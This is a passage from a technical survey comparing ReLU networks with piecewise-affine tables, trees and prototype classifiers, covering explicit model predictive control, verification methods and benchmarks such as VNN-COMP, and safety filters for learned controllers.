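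The number of crossings depended mainly on the number of units and only slightly on depth. Along random lines through the origin, a network had about one crossing per unit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training increased the density of regions along the final policy's path by only about 50%. The robot also returned to the same regions, because running is repetitive. Cohan and colleagues made these counts along paths and did not estimate how many regions a policy has in total.

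The total number of regions can still be enormous, because Hanin and Rolnick's bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A single layer of 50 units with ten inputs can have 13.4 billion regions. Trained networks with only one hidden layer can also come fairly close to the maximum. Wei and colleagues examined one with 64 units and five inputs that had 2.1 million regions inside its box, compared with a maximum of 8.3 million for the whole space. So although depth adds fewer regions in practice than in theory, a complete table is often still impractical.

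### Explicit model predictive control

Tables and networks can be compared directly in control engineering, because the ideal controller is sometimes exactly piecewise-affine. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller finds the sequence of actions that minimises an objective function over the next N steps, called the horizon, while respecting limits such as a maximum force. It applies the first action, measures the new state and plans again.

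If the system and its limits are linear and the objective is quadratic, then once the limits that the best plan reaches are known, the plan can be found by solving a set of linear equations. The best action is therefore an affine function of the current state. Each region contains the states whose best plans reach the same limits. In explicit MPC, engineers compute all the regions and formulas in advance, and the controller only has to look up the right formula.

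The number of regions makes memory a problem, because c limits have up to 2ᶜ combinations and a longer horizon adds more limits. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) states that the memory needed quickly becomes intractable for larger problems, and gives this as a reason to use networks.

Karg and Lucia tested whether networks could replace the table, using two simulated systems with four state variables each. One was a pair of masses connected by springs, with a horizon of 7 and 2,317 regions. The other was a pole balanced on a moving cart, with a horizon of 10 and 1,638 regions. They trained the networks to imitate the exact controller, using about 26,000 examples for the masses and 88,000 for the pole.

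The table below shows how much memory each controller's parameters take up and how much longer the controller took than the exact one to bring the system to rest, averaged over 10,000 simulations. The deep networks have six hidden layers, with 6 units per layer for the masses and 10 for the pole. The "refitted" tables use the regions of an exact controller with a shorter horizon and adjust only the formulas.

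| Controller | Masses: memory | Masses: extra time | Pole: memory | Pole: extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | 691.9 kB | 0% | 444.7 kB | 0% |
| Deep network | 1.93 kB | 1.5% | 4.77 kB | 3.8% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 2.02 kB | 12.5% | 5.63 kB | 6.0% |
| Larger refitted table | 431.8 kB | 2.0% | 191.5 kB | 89.7% |
| Smaller refitted table | 38.3 kB | 11.3% | 137.1 kB | 127.3% |
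| Polynomial | 2.00 kB | 40.7% | 2.00 kB | 127.6% |

The deep network used 0.28% of the exact table's memory on the masses task and 1.07% on the pole task. Karg and Lucia's text gives 0.23% for the masses, which does not match their own figures. On both tasks, the deep networks were faster and slightly smaller than those with one hidden layer.

Most of the exact table's memory is used to store the gate. At eight bytes per number, the table for the masses holds about 88,600 numbers. Each of the 2,317 formulas has five numbers, so together they take up at most 11,585. The gate's boundaries therefore account for at least 85% of the memory, and the same is true for the pole. Storing the gate more efficiently could make the table much smaller without changing any formula. Karg and Lucia tried search trees, which saved about a quarter of the memory at short horizons, but their software could not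 compute the trees for horizons of 3 or more.

The comparison also leaves out the memory for the program itself. On a microcontroller with 32 kB of working memory, the full code took 23.2 kB for the masses and 24.6 kB for the pole. A table would need code as well, so with code included, the networks would still use much less memory, but not several hundred times less.

More importantly, the networks only approximate the controller. For the masses, the network respected every limit from 97.7% as many starting states as the exact controller did, and for the pole, from 95.1% as many. A safety-critical system would need a way to correct the remaining cases.

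Karg and Lucia also prove that a ReLU network can represent any such controller exactly, but their construction isn't guaranteed to save memory. It uses two networks per output, and their depth grows with the number of regions. In a small example with two inputs and five regions, the networks store 74 numbers. A table of the five formulas and the boundaries between regions, of which there are at most ten, would store at most 45 numbers, not counting the outer edges of the domain. The large memory savings in the experiments therefore depend on accepting a small error.

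### Trees that approximate the controller

Allowing a small error can also save memory in a readable model. Ren, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees*, trained a tree with oblique splits and affine leaves to imitate an exact controller, and compared it with a ReLU network of about the same size. In their harder test, the exact controller had four state variables and 58,227 regions, and its formulas alone could take up to 291,135 numbers. The tree had 256 leaves, or 2,555 numbers by the formula above, and the network had 2,881.

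The tree's control performance was 0.46% worse than the exact controller's, and the network's was 0.26% worse. The network also matched the exact controller's actions more closely. Its typical error was 0.005, compared with 0.018 for the tree, where actions range from −0.2 to 0.2. Training took 38 minutes for the tree and 84 seconds for the network.

On this task, a tree controlled the system almost as well as a network with similar memory. Karg and Lucia's refitted tables probably did much worse on the pole because they had to use regions designed for a shorter horizon, while the tree learned its own splits. Much of the gap between tables and networks in their study may come from comparing an exact controller with an approximate one. The tree is too large to read as a whole, but a person can check any one action by following eight splits, each on a weighted sum of four inputs.

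### Exact tables with long horizons

Exact tables have also become more practical. In *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, Silva and Silvestre (2026) computed exact controllers for a spacecraft approaching another in orbit, with six state variables and three thrust directions, and stored each as a search tree.

| Horizon | Regions | Memory | Time to compute |
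|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,356 | 0.19 MB | 46 s |
| 11 | 11,854 | 0.95 MB | 63 s |
| 16 | 22,972 | 1.85 MB | 89 s |
| 51 | 131,131 | 10.5 MB | 707 s |

The number of regions grew roughly with the square of the horizon, far more slowly than the exponential worst case. These controllers plan only the first two moves freely and set the rest to zero, but a standard controller that plans all 51 moves had a similar number of regions, 122,498. The longer horizons divide the same flight into shorter steps. These results therefore don't show what would happen if the controller planned further into the future.

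Storing less in each region saved much more memory than reducing the number of regions. The standard controller with a horizon of 51 takes 500 MB if each leaf stores a formula for every planned move. The spacecraft uses only the first move before planning again, so storing only that move's formula reduces the memory to 9.85 MB without changing any action.

The reported sizes seem to leave out most of the gate. A formula for three outputs and six inputs has 21 numbers, so 131,131 formulas at four bytes per number already take 10.5 MB. A seven-number test at each branch would add about 3.5 MB. The total would still fit in the 32 MB of working memory on the small satellite computer that Silva and Silvestre use as a reference.

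No network was trained for comparison, and one might well be much smaller than the table. But once the table fits on the available computer, saving more memory has little value, and the table has the advantage of being exact.

### How fast a prediction is

A tree uses only one path and one leaf for each prediction, whereas a network normally uses all its weights. The table shows roughly how many multiplications one prediction takes in the example with 10 inputs and 100 pieces, assuming the trees are balanced and so have seven levels.

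| Model | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Tree, ordinary splits | 10 |
| Tree, oblique splits | 80 |
| Prototypes with affine maps | 1,010 |
| ReLU network | 1,376 |
| Table, checking every boundary | 3,010 |
| Local linear regression | 900,000 |

Local regression is slow because it weights all 10,000 examples and fits a new formula for each query. Ignoring distant examples can save time if there is a quick way to find the near ones.

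Doubling the number of leaves in a balanced tree adds only one level, so even very large trees are fast to evaluate. The spacecraft controller with 131,131 regions has at most 21 levels. One evaluation takes 291 arithmetic operations and, on a desktop processor, 86 nanoseconds on average and less than 300 at worst. Silva and Silvestre estimate that the satellite computer would take microseconds, or tens of microseconds without hardware support for decimal arithmetic. The controller has to compute a new action only once every 61 seconds.

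Operation counts can exaggerate the practical difference in speed. In the test by Ren and colleagues, the tree needed about 36 multiplications and the network about 2,770, yet the tree was only 2.5 times faster on average, at 64 microseconds compared with 163. Both programs were written in Python, whose overhead probably took up much of the time. The tree's advantage was larger in the worst case, at 120 microseconds compared with 1,800. Graphics processors would also narrow the gap when making many predictions at once, because they are very efficient at a network's large matrix multiplications and less efficient at following a different path through the tree for each input.

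How a program searches a table matters even more. Ren and colleagues' explicit controller took 0.73 seconds per action, about ten times as long as solving the planning problem from scratch. Their description suggests that it checked the regions one by one, so this figure is a poor guide to the speed of a table with a search tree.

Both trees and networks are much faster than standard model predictive control (MPC), which plans at every step. In *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (2025), a tree with linear formulas took about 1/850 as long as standard MPC in a test on a simulated chemical process. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a network for managing type 1 diabetes that needs 41 kB of storage and about 1 kB of working memory. Planning at every step took 180 times as long as running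 the network and would need at least 110 kB of working memory.

For images, a model that uses less memory can need more computation per prediction. A dense affine piece from 150,528 inputs to 1,000 classes has about 150 million parameters and needs about as many multiplications. ResNet-50 has a sixth as many parameters but needs about 4 billion multiplications, more than 25 times as many, because it applies each filter at many positions.

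## What can be proved about a piecewise-affine model

An accurate model can still give a dangerous output for an input that nobody tested. A certificate is a proof that this cannot happen for any input in a stated set. For the heating model, checking the corners of three rectangles was enough, and a similar method works for any list of affine pieces. Verifiers, programs that search for such proofs, can also handle ReLU networks, but they first have to work out which pieces matter.

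### Checking one region at a time

Suppose region k contains the inputs that satisfy the linear inequalities Gx ≤ h, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds a limit c. The check for this region is a linear program, which finds the largest value of a linear function under linear constraints:

maximise aₖ·x + bₖ subject to Gx ≤ h.

Standard software solves such problems quickly, even with thousands of inputs. If the maximum is at most c in every region, the property holds everywhere. If it is higher in some region, the solution is either an input that violates the property or a boundary point with such inputs right next to it.

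Trees with ordinary splits don't need a solver, because each region is a box and the signs of the weights determine which corner gives the maximum.

A reader can also check the resulting proof by hand. In windy weather, the heating model predicts 8 − 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂, where x₁ is at least −10 and x₂ is at most 20. Multiplying the first limit by 0.5 and the second by 0.2 gives −0.5x₁ ≤ 5 and 0.2x₂ ≤ 4, so the prediction is at most 8 + 5 + 4 = 17. Linear programming software can find such multipliers for any region.

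Other properties can be proved the same way. To prove that the predicted heating never rises with the temperature, one checks that no formula has a positive weight on temperature (the weights are 0, −0.5 and −0.5) and that the prediction never jumps up at 16 degrees. To prove that two models never differ by more than a given amount, one bounds the difference between their formulas wherever their regions overlap.

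### Handling many regions at once

Checking regions one by one is practical even for large tables. At one millisecond per linear program, checking the spacecraft controller's 131,131 regions would take about two minutes. The method becomes impractical when a question involves several predictions in a row, because the number of possible region sequences grows exponentially. A controller with 10 regions that acts five times has up to 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences.

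Mixed-integer programming puts all the regions into one problem. Bemporad encodes a PARC model with a variable δₖ for each region, which must be 0 or 1:

1. The δₖ must add up to 1, so the solver picks exactly one region.
2. Each inequality of region k gets an extra term M(1 − δₖ) on its larger side, where M is a large constant. If δₖ = 1, the term vanishes and the inequality applies. If δₖ = 0, the inequality is so loose that it has no effect.
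3. Similar constraints make the output equal to formula k when δₖ = 1.

The solver first lets each δₖ take fractional values. This turns the problem into a linear program whose maximum is at least as high as the true one. If the linear program's maximum is below the limit, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver fixes one δₖ at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process for both cases. This method, called branch and bound, saves time because the solver can drop a case, with all the combinations it contains, as soon as its bound is low enough.

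The solving time can still grow faster than the number of regions, as it did when Bemporad searched for an input that brings the output close to a target. Because that search involved a single prediction, solving one linear program per region would also have worked.

### Keeping a system within limits

Suppose a system has a state x, and its next state is x′ = 1.2x + u, where u is the control action. Without control, the state grows by 20% at every step. The controller applies u = −0.7x when x is between −1 and 1, and a fixed push of 0.7 towards zero when x is outside that range. Substituting these actions gives three affine pieces:

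| State | Next state | Range of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| −3 ≤ x < −1 | 1.2x + 0.7 | −2.9 to −0.5 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.5x | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1 < x ≤ 3 | 1.2x − 0.7 | 0.5 to 2.9 |

Every state in [−3, 3] leads to a state in [−3, 3]. The same is true at every later step, so checking a single step proves that a system that starts in the interval never leaves it.

Now suppose the true coefficient is 1.26 instead of 1.2. From x = 3, the next state is 1.26·3 − 0.7 = 3.08, so the proof no longer applies. The system escapes, because a push of 0.7 can now hold back only states up to 0.7/0.26 = 2.69. The arithmetic in the proof was correct, but the guarantee depended on the model of the system, which was off by 5%.

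A more cautious proof covers a range of coefficients. The interval [−3, 3] is safe for coefficients up to 1.233. The smaller interval [−2.6, 2.6] is safe even at 1.26, because 1.26·2.6 − 0.7 = 2.576, which is less than 2.6. A proof that allows for errors in the model therefore guarantees safety for fewer starting states.

### Proving that a system settles

A system can stay within limits without returning to its target. The usual proof that it returns uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. In the example with a coefficient of 1.2, V(x) = |x| works. Between −1 and 1, the distance from zero halves at each step. Farther out, it falls by 0.7 − 0.2|x|, which is at least 0.1 when |x| is at most 3. Starting from 3, the state enters the middle region after nine steps.

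A single simple formula is often not enough for a Lyapunov function. Suppose that x′ = −2x when x is positive and x′ = −0.25x otherwise. Starting from 1, the states are 1, −2, 0.5, −1, 0.25 and so on. They shrink in the long run, but |x| doubles at every other step, so neither |x| nor x² is a Lyapunov function. A function with one formula per region works, such as V(x) = 3x for positive x and V(x) = −x otherwise. Its values along the same path are 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.75.

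To prove that a general piecewise-affine system is stable, one gives each region i its own formula Vᵢ and proves that Vⱼ(x′) < Vᵢ(x) whenever x lies in region i and the next state x′ lies in region j. K regions can give K² pairs to check, and with affine formulas each pair takes one linear program. In the late 1990s, Mikael Johansson and Anders Rantzer developed a version with quadratic formulas, which convex optimisation finds automatically. If the search fails, the system may still be stable, since a finer division into regions might have worked.

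A single function can also prove both safety and stability, as |x| does in the first example. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) presents a method for finding a smooth function that does this when the control action is limited, and leaves larger systems to future work.

### Verified tree policies

Decision trees are a natural choice when a controller's properties must be proved. In 2018, Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network's policy. MoËT (2022) extended this to a mixture of trees. Both teams tested their methods on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, but proved safety for only the first 10 steps.

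König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, follow the system for much longer. Their trees have a constant action in each leaf, and the verifier tracks every state that the system could reach:

1. Start with a box that contains all possible starting states.
2. Cut the box along the tree's splits, so that each piece lies in one leaf and has one action.
3. For each piece, compute a box that contains every state it can lead to.
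4. Drop any box that lies inside another one with the same action.
5. Check the remaining boxes against the safety limits, and repeat from step 2.

The boxes in step 3 can be slightly too large, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

König and colleagues first checked six CartPole policies with near-perfect scores, three of them VIPER trees. All six passed for 10 steps, but none passed for 200, and one passed for only 27. Some of the failed checks could be false alarms, but they found real failures in two of the VIPER trees. One of these, a depth-10 tree, failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test with 1,000 random episodes would have had roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

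VESPA then retrains a failing tree from states that lead to the failure. Over 48 runs on CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same retraining from ordinary starting states gave 85.2. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs, and no policy reached 200 steps. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

On a simpler task, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, none of the 12 original policies passed. After retraining with counterexamples, König and colleagues proved in 53 of 60 runs that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Retraining without counterexamples achieved this in 46 runs, so much of the improvement came from further training and repeated checking. As in the interval example, these proofs assume that the equations of motion are exactly right.

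### Certificates for prototype classifiers

For a classifier, a common property to certify is robustness: the predicted class stays the same however an input changes, as long as it moves by less than some distance. Nearest-prototype classifiers have an especially simple certificate. Let d⁺ be the distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If the input moves by a distance r, d⁺ grows by at most r and d⁻ shrinks by at most r. The class therefore cannot change as long as r is less than

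(d⁻ − d⁺)/2.

With only two prototypes, the exact distance is also easy to compute. The boundary between them is flat, and the input's distance from it is

((d⁻)² − (d⁺)²)/(2D),

where D is the distance between the prototypes. Suppose the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the input is (1, 1), which belongs to the first. Then d⁺ = √2 ≈ 1.41 and d⁻ = √10 ≈ 3.16. The simple certificate guarantees a radius of 0.87, while the exact distance is (10 − 2)/8 = 1, because the boundary is the line x₁ = 2.

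The exact distance equals the simple bound multiplied by (d⁺ + d⁻)/D. This factor is large when an input is much farther from both prototypes than they are from each other, which is common for images. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) measured the difference on MNIST's handwritten digits with 4,000 prototypes. The average radius was 0.39 with the simple bound, 1.86 with the two-prototype formula and 1.99 with an exact calculation.

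With many prototypes, the class changes only when some prototype of another class becomes nearer than every prototype of the correct class. The exact calculation solves a small optimisation problem for each competing prototype. There are 3,600 such problems per digit, but the bounds that are quicker to compute ruled out nearly all of them, so the verifier solved fewer than two per digit on average and took about half a second.

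This speed depends on the distance measure. If the classifier measures distance by the largest single-pixel difference, computing the exact radius is NP-hard, so a proof can be hard even when a person can state the gate in one sentence.

The prototype classifier was 97.3% accurate on MNIST. At a radius of 1.58, its certified accuracy was 73.0%, which is the share of test digits it classified correctly with a proof that no change within that radius would alter the answer. The best of the five networks with deterministic guarantees had a certified accuracy of 62.8% at that radius and an ordinary accuracy of 97.0%. A method that adds random noise to a network's inputs had a higher certified accuracy than the prototype classifier at a radius of 1.5 (81.8% compared with 75.5%), but its guarantee is only probabilistic and it could certify nothing at a radius of 2.

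When the certificate had to cover changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel at once, on a scale from 0 to 1, the prototypes had a certified accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 93.1% for the best network. Prototypes also did badly on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where a classifier that measured distance between pixels had an ordinary accuracy of only 48.6%. Measuring distance between learned features helped a great deal, but it changes what the certificate covers.

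More recent networks have a higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the pixel-based prototypes' uncertified accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained to be easy to certify. One was 83.5% accurate, with a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Another was 57.2% accurate, with a certified accuracy of 35.5% for changes of up to 8/255. The best ordinary networks exceed 99% on CIFAR-10, so requiring a certificate removes much of a network's advantage in accuracy.

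### Why ReLU networks are harder to verify

Deciding whether a ReLU network can break a stated limit is NP-complete in general, because a small network can represent a logic puzzle. For example, the condition "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", where each variable is 0 or 1, fails only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The unit max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so adding up one such unit per condition counts the failed conditions. Two more units per variable add a tent-shaped function that is positive unless the variable is exactly 0 or 1. The total is zero only if every condition holds, so proving it is never zero means proving the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was always fast could solve every such puzzle quickly, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

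NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and in practice verifiers can often avoid examining every region. For example, the earlier network has units z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 4 and the output 2·max(0, z₁) − 3·max(0, z₂) + 1. If each input stays within 0.3 of its value at the point (3, 2), both z₁ and z₂ stay between 0.4 and 1.6. Both units are therefore always on, and a single affine formula gives the output for all these inputs.

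If each input can move by 0.6, both z₁ and z₂ range from −0.2 to 2.2, so either unit can switch off. To prove that the output stays below 3.5, the verifier replaces each max(0, z) with looser linear limits, which require the value to be at least 0, at least z, and no higher than the straight line from 0 at z = −0.2 to 2.2 at z = 2.2. The resulting linear program has a maximum of 3.57, which is too high to prove the bound. The verifier then splits the problem according to whether the first unit is on or off. The maxima are now 3.4 and −1.4, both below 3.5, which completes the proof. This takes two cases, while checking every region the box touches would take three. In a large network, splitting on a few units can replace a search through millions of regions.

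### What sizes are practical

The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe tested 13 tools in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear limits of this kind with branch and bound on graphics processors. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, each with either a proof or a counterexample. The table shows some of the benchmarks, and some of its time limits are averages.

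| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per question | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 100% |
| Photo classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 100% |
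| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 61.5% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but they are not piecewise-affine, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, had removed the easiest questions. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but that result is hard to trust because the benchmark contains few false properties that could expose a wrong proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

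α,β-CROWN answered many questions about the 300-unit collision-avoidance networks in about two seconds each. Some of these questions took days when researchers first posed them in 2017. Few controllers with a handful of inputs are now too large to verify. In the drone benchmark, however, the equations of motion are a small neural network trained to approximate a real quadrotor, so the proof applies only to that approximation.

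Image classifiers remain harder to verify. Even with 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 questions on the networks trained to be easy to certify. On the widest CIFAR-10 network, it ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, so the certified accuracy was 60.3% but the true figure could be as high as 74.6%. Each proof also covers only small changes to one image, whereas checking every region of a table or tree covers all inputs.

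The verifiers can be wrong too. One of the leading tools, NeuralSAT, gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none in the main track, although two researchers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. A long-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is for every tool to output a proof that other software can check. For a short list of affine pieces, the multipliers of each linear program already provide such proofs.

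### How much comes from having fewer regions

Results on two-level lattice networks suggest that the number of pieces strongly affects how hard a network is to verify. Each combines at most 64 affine functions of two inputs. The largest have 67 million parameters, most of them zeros, yet several verifiers solved every verification query on them. A large network can therefore be easy to verify if it computes a simple enough function.

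The way a model stores its pieces also matters. A unit that is always on simply outputs z, and for any number t,

z = max(0, z − t) − max(0, t − z) + t.

Replacing one such unit with the two on the right leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the verifier must then consider two units that can switch. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark uses similarly rewritten networks. Two tools still solved all of its instances, but several others solved fewer than half. A tree avoids this problem because its regions are explicit.

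Writing out a network's regions as a tree would give it the same advantage only if it had few regions. *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) turns a ReLU network into an exactly equivalent decision structure with an affine map in each leaf. Subtracting one network's structure from another's then gives every input where the two differ. In the worst case, however, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the networks, so the hard part becomes listing the pieces rather than checking them.

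Having few regions isn't always enough either. A CartPole tree of depth 7 has at most 128 leaves, but each step of the simulation can cut every box into several new ones, which is why VESPA ran out of memory. The advantage of a readable model is therefore clearest for questions about a single prediction, since most of the difficulty with long sequences of decisions comes from the repetition. None of these studies verified a tree and a network of equal accuracy on the same question, which would be the most direct way to measure the advantage.

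A proof about a readable model can sometimes carry over to a network. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak approximated a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft with a set of linear formulas, each with a margin of error. In a competition, verification tools had to determine for each formula whether the network's output always stays within the margin. Most of the leading tools answered all 60 questions, and the property held in 59. Wherever it holds, any limit proved for the linear formula also applies to the network once the margin is added.

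## Hybrids with neural networks and the guarantees they keep

A hybrid combines a neural network with a component that people can interpret or prove things about. It is meant to keep the network's accuracy and the other component's guarantees. The network's role determines how much of a guarantee remains.

| Role of the network | Guarantee | Inputs it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
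| Computes features for a readable classifier | Small changes to the input don't change the class | Inputs near a correctly classified example | A limit on how much the network stretches distances |
| Proposes actions that a safety filter corrects | The system stays within its limits | Starting states in a safe set | The system's equations, the safe set and a safe fallback |
| Imitates a proven controller | The system still settles | A set of starting states around the target | The system's equations and a bound on the imitation error |
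| Handles inputs that readable experts leave | Each covered input has a readable rule | Only inputs that the gate sends to an expert | A gate whose choice is itself certain |

### A readable classifier on learned features

Prototype classifiers have a simple robustness certificate but do badly on raw images. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) therefore uses a convolutional network to turn each image into 16 or 64 features, which the classifier compares with those of one prototype image per class. A person can look at the prototypes, but the certificate now covers changes in the features. It guarantees something about changes in the pixels only if there is a limit on how far a small pixel change can move the features.

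A Lipschitz constant is such a limit. The network φ is locally L-Lipschitz around an input x if, for every input y, the distance between φ(x) and φ(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y. If the classifier also gives the same answer everywhere within a distance ε of φ(x), then the full model gives the same answer everywhere within ε/L of x.

This holds because if y lies within ε/L of x, then φ(y) lies within L · ε/L = ε of φ(x), where the answer is the same. For example, if an image's features are at distance 1 from the right prototype and 3 from the nearest wrong one, the prototype certificate gives ε = (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If L = 2, the class cannot change while the image moves by less than 0.5. A small L does not by itself guarantee a large radius, because halving every feature halves both L and ε and leaves the radius ε/L unchanged.

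Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives a valid L, because a ReLU unit never increases distances. In the two-unit network described earlier, the first layer stretches distances by at most √2 and the second by at most √13, so L is at most √26 ≈ 5.1. This bound is exact where both units are on, but the true value is 2.8 where only the first is on. In larger networks the product can be far too high, and computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard even for two layers.

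Khan and colleagues encourage a small L but do not guarantee one. During training, they add random noise to each image and penalise the network if the features move more than 0.032 times as far as the pixels. They then freeze the network and train the prototypes. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images with and without the penalty, and how well the networks met this limit on pairs of original and noisy images.

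| Dataset | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Pairs that broke the limit | Average stretch (limit 0.032) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 25% | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 95% | 0.081 |
| Imagenette (photos, 10 classes) | 76.4% | 67.2% | 55% | 0.041 |

The robustness test used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. When the attack could change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalised prototype model still classified 52.9% of the digits correctly. The accuracy of every model trained without the penalty fell to almost zero.

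This result is empirical. The theorem doesn't certify it, because the theorem requires a limit that holds for every possible change, and the networks exceeded that limit even on random changes. Random changes are also a poor test of the worst case. A function that responds to only one direction among MNIST's 784 pixels has L = 1, but its output changes on average by only about 0.03 times the size of a random change, because nearly all of that change lies in directions the function ignores. An average of 0.028 could therefore occur with a true L about 30 times the limit.

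The 52.9% would not be a certificate even if the network had met the limit. Khan and colleagues apply the theorem to the straight-line distance between images, while the attack limits the change in each pixel. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.20 moves an image by 0.20 · √784 = 5.6. Another attack changed the model's answer after moving a digit by 2.93 on average, so a radius of 5.6 cannot be certified for most digits.

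A stronger attack might also lower the 52.9%, since this one used only one random starting point per image. Khan and colleagues cite a 2020 study that tested 49 published defences with a stronger set of attacks and found lower accuracy than originally reported in all but one case. They also say that in early experiments they mistakenly included the penalty in the attack's objective, which made the model look much more robust than it was.

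Enforcing the limit more strictly can greatly reduce accuracy. With the penalty at 100 times its lowest setting, the share of pairs that broke the limit fell to 4% on MNIST, and accuracy dropped by only 0.4 percentage points. On Imagenette, 13% of pairs still broke the limit, and accuracy fell from 76% to 31%.

### Correcting a network's actions

In control, a guarantee can hold whatever the network outputs. A safety filter checks each action the network proposes and changes it if the next state would be unsafe. The filter relies on a control-invariant set, which is a set of safe states from which at least one allowed action always keeps the system in the set. A system that starts in this set and takes only such actions never leaves it.

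Take the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u, with the safe set [−3, 3] and actions between −0.7 and 0.7. At x = 2.5, suppose the network proposes u = 0.2. The next state would be 3.2, which is outside the set. There are two common corrections:

- **Fallback.** The filter switches to a simple controller that engineers have already proved safe. Here it applies u = −0.7, and the next state is 2.3. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.
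- **Projection.** The filter applies the safe action closest to the network's. Here that is u = 0, and the next state is 3.

Projection interferes less but takes more computation. Karg and Lucia proposed it for linear systems with a convex safe set, where each correction requires solving a small quadratic program that involves only the next action. If the only limits are on the size of the action, clipping the action is enough.

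For piecewise-affine systems, the safe set is usually a union of many pieces, so projection requires mixed-integer programming at every step. He, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Safe Learning-based Control of Piecewise Affine Systems*, avoid this by combining projection with a fallback. Their filter, developed at Delft University of Technology, applies

u = u_s + λ(u_n − u_s),

where u_s is the fallback's action, u_n is the network's, and λ is the largest number between 0 and 1 that keeps the system safe. In the example, u = −0.7 + 0.9λ and the next state is 2.3 + 0.9λ, so λ is 0.78 and u is 0. With several actions to set at once, the result can be further from the network's proposal than a projection would be. But the next state is an affine function of λ, so each piece of the safe set gives a linear or quadratic condition, and the filter can find λ by simple arithmetic.

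He and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car, using a model with nine affine regions and two state variables, sideways speed and rate of turning. The filter took less than 0.4 milliseconds per action, compared with 44 to 85 milliseconds for mixed-integer projection. Two neural network controllers stayed within the limits in 20% and 16% of runs without a filter, and in 97.7% to 100% with this one, depending on how detailed the safe set was.

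### Why the safe set is the hard part

The filter's proof assumes that the safe set and the fallback are correct, but these experiments used learned versions of both. Using a standard method, He and colleagues first found a safe ellipse that covers only about 13% of the permitted states. Some of the other states are probably unsafe, but a filter restricted to the ellipse would also rule out many good actions.

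They therefore enlarged the set using data. For 10,000 states, a solver checked whether the car could reach the ellipse within seven steps without breaking a limit. They trained a classifier, built from up to 30 simple shapes, to identify the states that could. A version with ten ellipses classified 96.5% of states correctly. The errors matter because a filter often lets the system go to the edge of the set, where misclassification is most likely. To allow for this, they tightened the limits by 5% during training, but they acknowledge that nothing guarantees the learned set is invariant.

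The safety rates are therefore simulation results, not guarantees. They are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 runs per setting. Even with no failures in 128 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 2%.

One could prove such a filter safe by checking that the fallback keeps the system inside the set from every state in it. For a piecewise-affine fallback and a set with flat sides, this is the region-by-region check from the previous section. The Delft fallback is a network with smooth units, so it would need a different verifier.

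The filter also needs the correct equations. He et al. assume that the model is known exactly and that nothing disturbs the system. In the example system, a 5% error in the coefficient was enough to let the state escape, and a filter built on the wrong coefficient can fail in the same way.

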